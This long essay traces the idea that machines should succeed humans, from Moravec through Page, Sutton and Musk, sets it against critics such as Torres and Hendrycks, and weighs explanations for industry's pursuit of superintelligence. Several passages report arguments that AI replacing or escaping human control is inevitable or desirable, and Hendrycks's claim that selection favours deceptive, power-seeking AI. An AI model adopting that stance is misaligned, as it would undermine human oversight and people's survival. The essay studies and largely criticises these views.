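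Governments took up the word "superintelligence" in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*), so Beijing has been more cautious about the term than Washington. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and these measures would look much the same whatever the company was building.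 Five days later, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

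## The idea that machines should succeed humans

Moravec expected superintelligence to replace people, while companies that aim to build it usually say it will serve people. Near the end of his 1978 essay, he predicted that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe, and he suggested uploading for anyone who wanted to keep up. Bernal had imagined a similar succession in 1929, with ordinary humanity dwindling to a relic. Moravec gave reasons for expecting succession and separate reasons for not minding it, and people in the AI industry still use both.

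### Why Moravec expected it

Moravec thought of culture as a faster kind of evolution. In both, many variations arise, the ones that work survive, and successes from different lines are combined. But a useful gene spreads only as fast as its carriers have offspring, whereas people can exchange ideas in an afternoon and often predict a result before trying it. Human bodies and brains still depend on genetic evolution, but engineers design both a machine's body and its mind, so both can improve at the speed of culture.

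Moravec then argued that competition would favour the machines, because the societies able to expand fastest come to dominate. His example was the settlement of space. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had recently proposed huge orbiting habitats for people, and Moravec expected people to build some. But habitats need air and artificial gravity, while machines could work in open sunlight and hard radiation. They could also turn lunar rock into automatic factories that made more machines. In a mixed society, he argued, people would become more and more of a "parasitic drag". Communities with fewer people would grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero.

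That ratio can approach zero while the number of people rises. Suppose two communities start at the same size, one mostly machines and doubling every five years, the other mostly people and doubling every ten. After a century the machine community has grown about a millionfold and the human one about a thousandfold, so the human community is about a thousandth the size of the other. The argument therefore shows that people would become a tiny minority, not that they would die out. For that to happen, the machines would also have to take the resources people need to live.

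Moravec later said that machines would probably succeed humans. In a 1995 profile in *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he described people retiring comfortably on Earth while robots worked for them under strict corporate laws. Some machines would leave for space, evolve into "superintelligent wildlife", and eventually convert all the materials around the Earth into more machines.

The profile also shows that faster growth leads to dominance only if nobody enforces rules against it. Moravec did not discuss laws in 1978, but by 1995 he was calling the design of the machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does". If laws can hold the machines back for generations, evolutionary pressure alone does not decide the outcome, and people have some choice in it.

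### Why he did not mind

Moravec defended succession separately, in the next paragraph of the essay, where he wrote that it "may not be as bad as it sounds" and gave three reasons. First, the machines could keep everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could re-create living people if they ever had reason to. Second, everyone dies anyway and can hope to live on only through children and culture, so people should be happy to see their culture become as capable as possible. Third, a civilisation that held its machines back would eventually meet a virus, an asteroid or an alien invader that it could not handle.

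By Moravec's figures in "Pigs in Cyberspace", eight billion people with simulated bodies would need less than one part in 10^26 of the solar system's storage, so even slightly considerate machines could fulfil the promise to keep everything. But the promise depends on that consideration. Moravec wrote only that this "should" happen, and his own argument about drag implies that sentiment would give machines no competitive advantage.

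He extends his point about death from individuals to the whole species. People who accept their own death usually count on others living after them, so they can still be appalled by the end of humanity. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that many of the things people care about, such as research into a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if they knew humanity would end soon after they died.

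The argument about asteroids and viruses is the strongest of the three, but it supports having very capable machines without giving any reason for people to disappear once they have them. It also implies that people could hold the machines back, since otherwise there would be no need to warn them against trying.

Moravec's approval grew warmer over time. *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile (Platt, 1995), reports that he considered the replacement of humans desirable as well as inevitable. According to Infobae, he said on the 1999 publicity tour for *Robot* that producing artificial offspring that surpassed us as far as possible was the most exalted role he could imagine for humanity. Critics have sometimes quoted his predictions as if they expressed approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, is subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct"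 and opens with a passage from *Mind Children* that only predicts that humanity's "artificial progeny" will usurp it. The 1999 remark would have supported the subtitle much better because it expresses approval.

### Who expects it now, and who welcomes it

Larry Page of Google is the best-known supporter of succession, although he has not set out the view in public. Musk has said several times, including in a television interview in April 2023, that the two men argued about AI and that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk had reason to make Page look bad, since he describes OpenAI as his answer to Google, but the physicist Max Tegmark also heard them argue, at a party in the Napa Valley. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and thought the outcome would almost certainly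 be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark also remembered the accusation of speciesism. Later accounts place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party but disagree about whether this was in 2013 or 2015.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped create reinforcement learning, the method of training programs by reward, has made the case under his own name. In a talk called "AI Succession", which he recorded for a Shanghai conference in 2023, he said people should prepare for succession and not fear it, and he quoted Moravec. In September 2025 he gave his reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast:

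1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a common decision about AI.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI, was inevitable. This argument relies less on biology than Moravec's and needs no assumptions about space. Its weak point is the first step, because countries have agreed to ban some technologies without a world government, and most have kept to the ban on biological weapons. Sutton was more tentative about whether to approve of succession. He told Patel that people could regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified, and he was struck by how much this seemed to be a choice.

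The accelerationists are a loose online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. In the movement's founding notes, published under pseudonyms in July 2022, two members declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The notes are first-hand evidence only of their writers' views, and many people who adopted the movement's label seem to have wanted only faster technology and less regulation.

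The evidence Wright offers in Gizmodo's September 2026 article, whose headline says the end of humanity "has always been part of the plan" in Silicon Valley, has the same difficulty. He names the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, along with Musk. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated but then said yes, adding that he wanted technology to transform the whole human body. Andreessen dismissed "existential risk" in his 2023 manifesto as one of many "zombie ideas", and Wright himself describes the manifesto's ambition as making humanity the master of the cosmos. Neither statement endorses machines taking over, since Thiel hopes to alter people and Andreessen to empower them.

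Anonymous remarks go further. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), published in *The Guardian* on 31 May, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were "the last generation of humans who will need to think about procreating biologically" and could upload their consciousnesses instead. The quotation is a guest's paraphrase, and Spinney names neither the guest nor the host. Jaron Lanier told *Vox* that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some refuse to have a "bio baby" in case it makes them feel attached to the biological world. Lanier has long experience of the industry, but he named nobody and likes to exaggerate for effect.

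| Who and when | Expects succession | Welcomes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page, 2013 or 2015 | Yes | Yes | Second-hand, from Musk and from Tegmark, who was present |
| Accelerationists' notes, 2022 | Partly | Yes | First-hand, by two writers under pseudonyms |
| Richard Sutton, 2023 and 2025 | Yes | Mostly | First-hand |
| Peter Thiel, June 2025 | Unclear | No, but wants people transformed | First-hand |
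| Elon Musk, April 2025 and summer 2026 | Increasingly | No | First-hand posts and an interview |
| Dinner host in Spinney, 2026 | Yes, by uploading | Yes | Anonymous, through an anonymous guest |

### Musk's change of mind

Musk was at first the main opponent of this idea. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he told Demis Hassabis in 2012 that a colony on Mars would let humanity survive a disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this increasingly likely. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Sam Altman borrowed the phrase in a 2017 blog post, where he guessed that people could either be the boot loader and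 fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with the machines. Moravec had offered the patients in his imagined surgery much the same choice.

When Musk repeated the remark in April 2025, he no longer included the hope he had first expressed. He went further in an interview with *The Economist* in the summer of 2026, saying that AI might exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years and that it would be vanity to think he could control it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Najodważniejsza prognoza Muska*. He compared people to chimpanzees, which do not control humans. He did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity, but Népszava's *Kié lesz az MI által teremtett jövő?* reports that he would probably not press a button to stop AI development.

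Népszava interprets this as resignation more than optimism, which seems right. Musk now accepts most of Moravec's prediction without sharing his pleasure in it. His resignation is convenient, because he owns an AI company and would have to stop it if he thought stopping was possible. He still supports some precautions, and proposed in the same interview that competing companies test one another's new models before release and be able to recommend a delay.

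### The case against

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the idea that machines should succeed humans and rejects the hope that people could escape succession by uploading. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that an upload would be another mind, not the original person. Philosophers disagree about this, but if Torres is right, Moravec's patients would also be replaced, only earlier than everyone else.

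Torres calls the wish to do away with biology "digital eugenics". The eugenicists of the twentieth century wanted some groups of humans to dominate the others, while the new kind want a different species to dominate all humans. The comparison fits in that both rank lives by ability and conclude that the lower-ranked should make way. It fits less well where people would only upload themselves, since eugenicists sterilised people by force. Torres also claims that replacement by separate AIs has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, citing Lanier's remarks and a symposium called "Worthy Successor", held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who ran it, says that AI founders attended, but attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the idea. Nobody has published a survey showing how many people in the industry do.

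Faggella's position is more careful than the word "extinction" suggests. He has defined a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. This definition allows people to reject any particular machine as unworthy, and many AI safety researchers would reject everything that present methods are likely to produce.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, began from almost the same premise as Moravec and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competitive pressure will lead companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, and that the systems best at spreading will become the most common. Such selection favors deception and the pursuit of power, and it favors kindness to humans only when kindness helps a system spread. He therefore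 wanted people to restrain the competition. His argument is a serious problem for Moravec, who relied on competition to produce the successors and on their goodwill to preserve what people value. Evolution has also produced cooperation and parental care, so the successors would not necessarily be selfish, but people would be taking a large risk by letting competition determine their traits.

Other researchers say little about succession itself because they regard it as a catastrophe to prevent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about people using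 AI to oppress and kill others, a danger that does not require machines to have ambitions of their own.

### The comparison with children

Much of the appeal of succession comes from comparing machines to children, as Moravec did in the title *Mind Children*. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he wrote that machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but would later leave to seek their own fortunes while humans, their elderly parents, quietly faded away. Sutton uses the same comparison when he asks whether parents would want a button that could switch off a child who did wrong.

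The lack of shared genes is not a good objection. Adoptive parents pass on a language, habits and values without passing on genes, and few people think their children are less theirs. Language models are more literally descendants of human culture than anything Moravec planned, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. But they don't necessarily share the values in that writing, which includes successful lies as well as arguments for honesty.

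Machines succeeding humans would also differ in timing from children succeeding their parents. Parents age and die, so their children take over a place that was about to be empty. A species does not age in this way. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. The machines would also displace human children, who have at least as good a claim to be the next generation. Arena Magazine makes a sympathetic case for humans serving as a boot loader for machines, noting that immigrants who came through Ellis Island did the same for their descendants. But those immigrants chose to go, and their grandchildren were people who could remember them with gratitude.

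Most people have had no say in whether machines should succeed humans. Having a child is a decision for one or two people, and it does not normally put the neighbours' lives at risk. A few companies are now building the machines, while billions of people would live with the result. Gwern suggested that Moravec's interviewer ask whether people have the right to create a species that will dispose of them. Supporters could answer that no generation asks permission before it changes the world for the next. That is a fair reply about railways or the internet, but those inventions did not stop the next generation from existing.

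Sutton's button also raises a difficulty for keeping machines under human control. If a machine can suffer and has wishes of its own, switching it off for convenience may be wrong, and building it to obey may be worse. But parents control small children and the law restrains dangerous adults, so respect for a child has never required giving up all control.

The case for succession then depends on whether the machines are conscious, which parents can take for granted about a human child. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that competition might produce a society full of astonishing technology with nobody left who could enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children." Moravec's argument from competition cannot exclude this, because a machine's success in expanding depends on what it does, not on what it feels. Anyone as sure as Moravec was that a faithful program must be conscious can regard the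 risk as small. For anyone less sure, the case for succession depends on a question that no experiment has answered.

### Moravec at 77

Moravec did not withdraw the forecast when Kagan-Kans interviewed him in 2026. According to Huxiu, he said that people would have to make way for the machines in any case, although he no longer trusted designers to control the machines' motives. Infobae reports that he also expected the machines to follow their own path and to evolve together with one another and whatever else was around. This picture is less comforting than the one in *Mind Children*. Moravec seems to have kept his conclusion after losing one of its main supports, because people have much less reason to trust machines whose motives they cannot shape.

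He also recalled a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become one of AI's harshest critics. Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity, and the audience clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec's response was that no species lasts forever. In Infobae's retelling he said this to Weizenbaum, while in Huxiu's he only thought it. Either way, it is a poor answer to the charge, because the fact that everyone eventually dies does not excuse murder.

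Illness and age had taken away much of his old enthusiasm. He sounded slightly embarrassed by how he had been, and said he used to get a bit manic. He did not expect to see the postbiological world. Even in the 1990s, he said, he had not expected to live long enough to upload his own mind, and by 2026 he no longer wanted to. It sounded uncomfortable and a little painful to him.

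## Why industry came to take the speculation seriously

Technology companies now spend enormous sums on one half of Moravec's forecast, building machines that surpass people, and almost nothing on the other half, moving human minds into machines. Historians, critics and insiders have offered six main explanations for why the industry came to believe any part of the forecast: its proponents' scientific standing, predictions that gave dates, religious hopes expressed in technical terms, engineers who were good at promotion, an ideology shared by rich backers, and commercial advantage. Many engineers would say more simply that people noticed AI systems improving.

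Well-chosen examples can make any of these explanations sound convincing, but two comparisons help to tell them apart. The first is between backers who gave money before AI had achieved much and those who gave it only afterwards. The second is between superintelligence, which became a company goal, and uploading, which did not, although the two ideas had the same authors, readers and patrons.

### The six explanations

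Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all had solid credentials in science or engineering, which could have persuaded executives who were unable to judge an argument about neurons themselves. If credentials explained industry's support, it should have come soon after the books appeared, with the writers' own colleagues among the first to offer it. It should also have extended to uploading, since the same people vouched for that.

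Moravec and Kurzweil also gave dates and numbers, so readers could check their curves against the computers on sale each year. In his essay for CenSAMM, Geraci conceded that measurable progress is a more promising basis for prediction than a vision in the night, but he doubted that such curves could allow for surprises or economic limits. If the forecasts persuaded people, belief should have spread gradually as new computers kept matching the curves.

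Geraci's own explanation is that the books repeat the promises of ancient religious writings about the end of the world. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian examples: alienation from this world, longing for a heavenly one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complained that biological minds learn slowly and then die, expected a world of computation, and offered uploading as the way to enter it. They also thought that a powerful enough computer could resurrect the dead by simulating them.

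In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) also drew a parallel between the order of events in the Christian version and in Moravec's. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, while in Moravec's, people enjoy a comfortable retirement among robots before machines replace biological life.

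The historian David Noble had argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the connection was far older than computers. He thought medieval Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost, and that modern engineers, including AI researchers, inherited this hope. If Geraci and Noble are right, uploading should have been more popular than superintelligence, because it offers eternal life. Interest should also have been strongest in countries with a Jewish or Christian past.

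The historian Patrick McCray, who wrote the essay on Bernal's newspaper coverage, combined "visionary" and "engineer" into "visioneer". According to Library Journal's review of his book *The Visioneers*, the word describes people who promote a technical dream both inside and outside the research community, and describe what a field could become with proper funding. His two main examples are Drexler and Gerard O'Neill, the designer of space colonies. Publishers Weekly's review describes visioneers as hybrids of futurist, scientist and charismatic promoter, which fits Moravec and Kurzweil well. The Times Higher Education reviewer called the category fuzzy and found it a little too easy to think of further candidates. The idea still implies that early money should have come from people who had met the promoters, whether or not there were results.

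The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres proposed the best-known ideological explanation in 2023. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper, begins by asking how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is a group of seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should work towards a good one
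- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- Rationalism, the online community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders and descend from eugenics. The summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute divides that history into two waves. In the first, Francis Galton's followers tried to control who had children, and their movement declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it theoretically possible to alter people within a single generation.

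The science journalist Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The political scientist Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker describes a loose community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, that drew its vision from analytic philosophy and science fiction long before models like ChatGPT existed. If a shared ideology drove the investment, the backers should have been believers who invested early and also funded uploading.

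A more cynical explanation is commercial. A company that says it is building a machine able to do any job can justify almost any share price and recruit people who want to take part in something historic. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he said he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. If business advantage was the main reason, companies should have started talking about superintelligence when doing so began to help them raise money and recruit.

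### Who paid before the results

In October 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a competition for recognising objects in photographs. Their neural network got about 15 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Few people outside the field had paid much attention to neural networks before then, but large companies soon began hiring the researchers who had developed them.

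| When | Who paid whom | Amount | What AI could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel, the Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000 in matching gifts | Very little |
| About 2010 | Thiel's fund, DeepMind | About $2.25 million | A plan and no product |
| 2013 | Google, Hinton's company | Reported $44 million | The 2012 competition |
| 2014 | Google, DeepMind | Reported $400 million or more | A program that taught itself several Atari games |
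| 2015 | Musk, Altman, Thiel and others, OpenAI | $1 billion pledged, much less paid | Good image and speech recognition |
| 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | $1 billion | A program that wrote passable paragraphs |
| 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported $10 billion | ChatGPT |

Payments made before the dividing line come to about a five-thousandth of the total. Nearly all the money followed results, so the amounts strongly favor the simple explanation.

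Hassabis later recalled of DeepMind that "finding initial funding for this was very hard". An angel investor who quotes him in Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) thinks the refusals were reasonable because the company had no product or revenue. By then, *Mind Children* had been out for more than twenty years and Kurzweil had been publishing his curves for about ten. The books had persuaded Legg but not these investors. This suggests that neither Moravec's and Kurzweil's standing nor their forecasts explain why people invested, though the forecasts plainly helped to decide who founded the company.

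Thiel's Founders Fund was the important exception. According to company filings reported by Pulse, it held 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, at the time of the sale, while Hassabis held 21 per cent. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* had described the fund and a trust led by Musk as small investors. Jaan Tallinn, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute, mattered less than some accounts suggest. According to a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent.

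Hassabis's approach to Thiel is good evidence for McCray's kind of explanation. He reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and Business Insider reports that he had spent a year preparing to win Thiel over with chess. But ideology explains the event almost as well, since Thiel was already funding the institute that ran the Summit.

However, an investor did not need to believe in superintelligence to find the bet attractive. At the $600 million price that Pulse assumed, the fund's shares were worth about $164 million, or 73 times its first investment. An investor who expects that return if a company succeeds can break even on average with about a 1 in 73 chance of success. The true multiple was probably smaller, because the fund may have added money in later rounds.

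Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's first donors, who gave to a non-profit and received no shares. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten recalls that in 2015 it was "kind of crazy" to expect any profit in AI. This is one person's memory, from someone who reports knowing people worried about AI risk at the time. Some donors also had businesses that might benefit, including Amazon's cloud computing division. But the main founders had said both privately and publicly that they feared what Google might build, and the non-profit structure fits that motive better than greed.

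Sutskever and most of OpenAI's first staff were machine-learning researchers, so Farrell overstates the case when he writes that rationalists and longtermists founded it. He is more convincing about what happened next. Improving language models meant training them on ever more data with expensive chips, which only commercial backers could afford, and the need for their money changed the organisation. By 2019, talk of general AI was helping to raise a billion dollars, so from about then the commercial explanation is stronger than the ideological one.

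Farrell compares the role of belief in superintelligence to that of religion in Max Weber's account of capitalism. Weber argued that Calvinists, afraid of damnation, worked hard and built up the capital the modern economy needed to start. Once established, he thought, capitalism no longer depended on their religion. Perhaps belief in superintelligence likewise persuaded a few people to begin work that seemed speculative and unaffordable, and the work later paid for itself. Farrell adds "Perhaps not", and the idea can't be tested.

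One episode suggests that the belief did make a difference. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they had tested mainly on translation. Google used it to improve its products. OpenAI had access to the same good results, but it had been founded to build a general intelligence. It trained a series of ever larger transformers to predict text, and released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. Google would probably have done the same a few years later anyway.

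### Why uploading was left behind

Credentials, computing trends and promotion do not explain why industry took superintelligence more seriously than uploading, because uploading had them too. Moravec and Kurzweil endorsed both ideas, and the cheaper computing their curves projected helps emulation as much as it helps AI. *Extropy* and the Singularity Summit gave both ideas a platform.

AI produced results, and brain emulation mostly did not. Researchers have simulated a fly's brain but still cannot simulate a mouse's. AI could also be useful before it was finished. A company a tenth of the way to superintelligence may have a translation program or a coding assistant to sell, while one a tenth of the way to uploading has a preserved brain and no revived person who can confirm to customers that the method works.

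Industry also took superintelligence seriously because people feared that a careless rival would build it first, which was one reason for founding OpenAI and later Anthropic. Uploading never had a similar race to draw in money, because a rival's success would not threaten anyone in the same way, at least until the copies started competing for jobs, as Hanson imagined.

Some of the patrons did not want uploading either. Torres reports that when it came up in Thiel's 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Thiel said "I'd rather have my body" and did not want "just a computer program that simulates me". Philosophers had objected to Moravec in almost the same words. Thiel has funded life extension and AI, which is consistent with his stated preference.

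In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker described the movement's aims differently. He said that believers in the Singularity generally see a longer life as a stage on the way to immortality through uploaded consciousness. If so, they seem to be neglecting their own goal, but Becker's account suggests that they expect a superhuman AI to solve the problem for them. On that view, a dollar spent on AI is also a dollar spent on uploading. Such people may well exist, but their spending looks the same as that of someone who has never heard of uploading, so it is not evidence for Becker's claim.

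The idea that molecular machines would bring abundance and end disease had a best-known author in Drexler, as well as a community, wealthy listeners and access to politicians, much as superintelligence did. In 2005 the Foresight Institute invited the physicist Richard Jones to a weekend meeting in San Francisco, where he met Drexler, Merkle and others who held this view. In Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones recalls that the audience included dot-com millionaires, senior people from the defence industry and the odd congressman. He judges that the idea has since made close to zero progress.

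Some supporters of Drexler's machines blame their failure on a scientific establishment that shut him out. Jones thinks American scientists did treat Drexler unfairly, but he doubts that this explains the failure. If a billion dollars a year for a decade could have made the machines work, he argues, Europe or East Asia would have done it. According to the publisher's description of McCray's book on the bookseller Readings' site, O'Neill and Drexler also had difficulty funding their work and overcoming their colleagues' doubts. McCray's explanation therefore covers how such ideas survive before they produce results, but not which of them become industries.

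Only two explanations pass this second test on their own: AI systems improved, and partial success was profitable. The profits depended on the improvement, since nobody could have sold a coding assistant that did not work.

### Replies to Geraci

Geraci's parallels are real, and Kurzweil strengthened Geraci's case by calling his own subject a spiritual quest and discussing the need for a new religion. But resemblance is weak evidence that one idea came from another, as it was with Bernal and Moravec. People who don't want to die may well imagine living forever, whether or not they have read the Book of Revelation. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted the wish for uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, although he thinks the connection is clear in hindsight. Noble's version is even harder to test. If religious hope lies behind Western technology in general, it cannot explain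 why investors wanted AI in 2015 and not in 1990.

Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a conference held in the garden of the Panacea Society, a religious community in Bedford, England. They do not compare the Society with the believers in superintelligence, but the contrast is useful. Mabel Barltrop founded the Society in 1919, and most of her followers were wealthy single women and widows. They waited for Jesus to return to Bedford, which they believed was the site of the Garden of Eden, and ran a publicity campaign to make the bishops open a sealed box of prophecies, but the bishops ignored them. The Society had a prophet, a promise of eternal life, rich supporters and a talent for publicity, but outsiders had no independent reason to think the promise was coming true, whereas believers in superintelligence could point to better computers every year and, after 2012, to better AI.

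Geraci's strongest evidence is his comparison with Japan. Shinto finds spiritual power in natural and manufactured objects, and in the early days of industrial robots, Japanese factories often held ceremonies where a Shinto priest welcomed the robots and workers offered flowers. Geraci argues that Japanese writers on robots therefore did not need an escape from the body, so the American story is only one of several possible ones. Religion may well have shaped how people in each country felt about robots.

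The comparison no longer explains companies' goals well, though. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese company SoftBank, told his shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek has named general AI as its goal since its founding in 2023. Jones quotes the writer Dan Wang's opposite view, that Silicon Valley is "building God in a box" while China treats AI as a tool to harness. Wang may be right about Chinese policy overall. Son and DeepSeek could also have taken the goal from Americans. But Son has invested heavily in OpenAI, whose results are probably enough to explain his enthusiasm.

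Geraci and Robinson also published an essay by Syed Mustafa Ali, which they praised as a vital contribution. Ali objected that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. His point is relevant to whose future the books describe, since nearly all the writers were white men in rich countries, but it does not explain the timing any better than Geraci does.

Geraci could reply that the hope of salvation has moved from uploading to AI. Farrell notes that Amodei expects AI to cure most cancers and double the human lifespan, much as alchemists expected the Philosopher's Stone to heal disease and prolong life. This may describe how some executives feel. But if people can move their religious hopes from uploading to AI when uploading disappoints, almost any outcome would fit the theory.

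### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

The best-documented part of Gebru and Torres's thesis is the set of personal connections, such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's roots in transhumanism. Critics mostly object that it treats the seven movements as one.

Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, that Torres had misunderstood the philosophies and taken thought experiments out of context. James Hughes, the sociologist who criticised the Extropians' politics, wrote with Eli Sennesh that the acronym TESCREAL amounts to a left-wing conspiracy theory and lumps together contradictory views. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." However, Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010.

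Most of these critics belong to the movements or sympathise with them, so their irritation is not surprising. The most damaging criticism came from Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI ethics, who called the thesis highly polemical and said it ignores other strands in AI's history. Many of the people who made language models possible came to AI through psychology, statistics or translation. Hinton, for example, wanted to understand how the brain learns.

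The eugenics claim is the weakest part of the thesis. Early transhumanists did have ties to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. But a movement's origins do not establish its members' motives. Many effective altruists give most of their money to prevent malaria, which is hard to describe as eugenics. The thesis also does not easily explain why MIRI wants governments to halt OpenAI's work when both belong to the bundle. Gebru and Torres answer that both camps use visions of utopia or extinction to justify what they want to do. That describes the companies fairly well, but MIRI is asking for restrictions rather than permission.

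Becker can also be criticized for generalizing about technologists. He told StarTalk that almost all the technology executives he asked for interviews refused, so he had to rely largely on their published writings, which are partly advertising. One reviewer quoted on Book Marks' page for *More Everything Forever* thought that not all, "or even most", technologists are as blinkered as he suggests. Farrell, who likes the book, similarly thinks that the great majority of the community are not unusually hypocritical, and that founders whose next round of funding depends on a belief face far more temptation than ordinary engineers.

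The thesis is most useful for the years before 2015, when a small group of people who knew one another kept the subject alive and found its first funding. It explains little about Microsoft, which didn't need a theory of the far future to see that a program able to write software would be worth selling.

### Whether the credibility is deserved

Explaining why people came to believe something doesn't establish whether they were right. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* summarises Becker's verdict on the whole vision as "implausible and morally fraught". His main scientific objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a computer can simply increase. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about machines a thousand times smarter than people, but a feedback loop like Moravec's needs only machines that are good at designing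 machines, even if their other abilities are uneven.

Jones believes companies have made general AI easier to reach by redefining it. A decade ago, he writes, anyone who discussed it would have assumed that it would have agency and some kind of consciousness, while the current definition is a machine that can reproduce any economically productive human activity. He is mistaken about consciousness, at least for the most influential authors, since Bostrom deliberately left that question open in his 1998 definition of superintelligence. The newer definition is also not obviously weaker, as it would include plumbing and surgery. Jones's criticism that it is vague is more convincing. He thinks Becker is too dismissive of language models and expects them to have real economic effects, but he still saw them as a long way from the all-knowing oracle that Altman's speeches imply. He was writing about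 a book he had read in 2025, and the models have improved a good deal since.

Experts disagree about how close such machines are, and their answers depend heavily on the question. Farrell writes that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubt that current approaches will lead to self-improving general AI any time soon. The survey behind this claim, published in March 2025, found that 76 per cent of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This finding is narrower than Farrell's claim. The question gave no deadline, and someone who answered "unlikely" could still expect a new method to succeed within ten years.

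Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest survey, of 2,778 published AI researchers, in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the combined forecast for the full automation of all occupations did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The gap of nearly seventy years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

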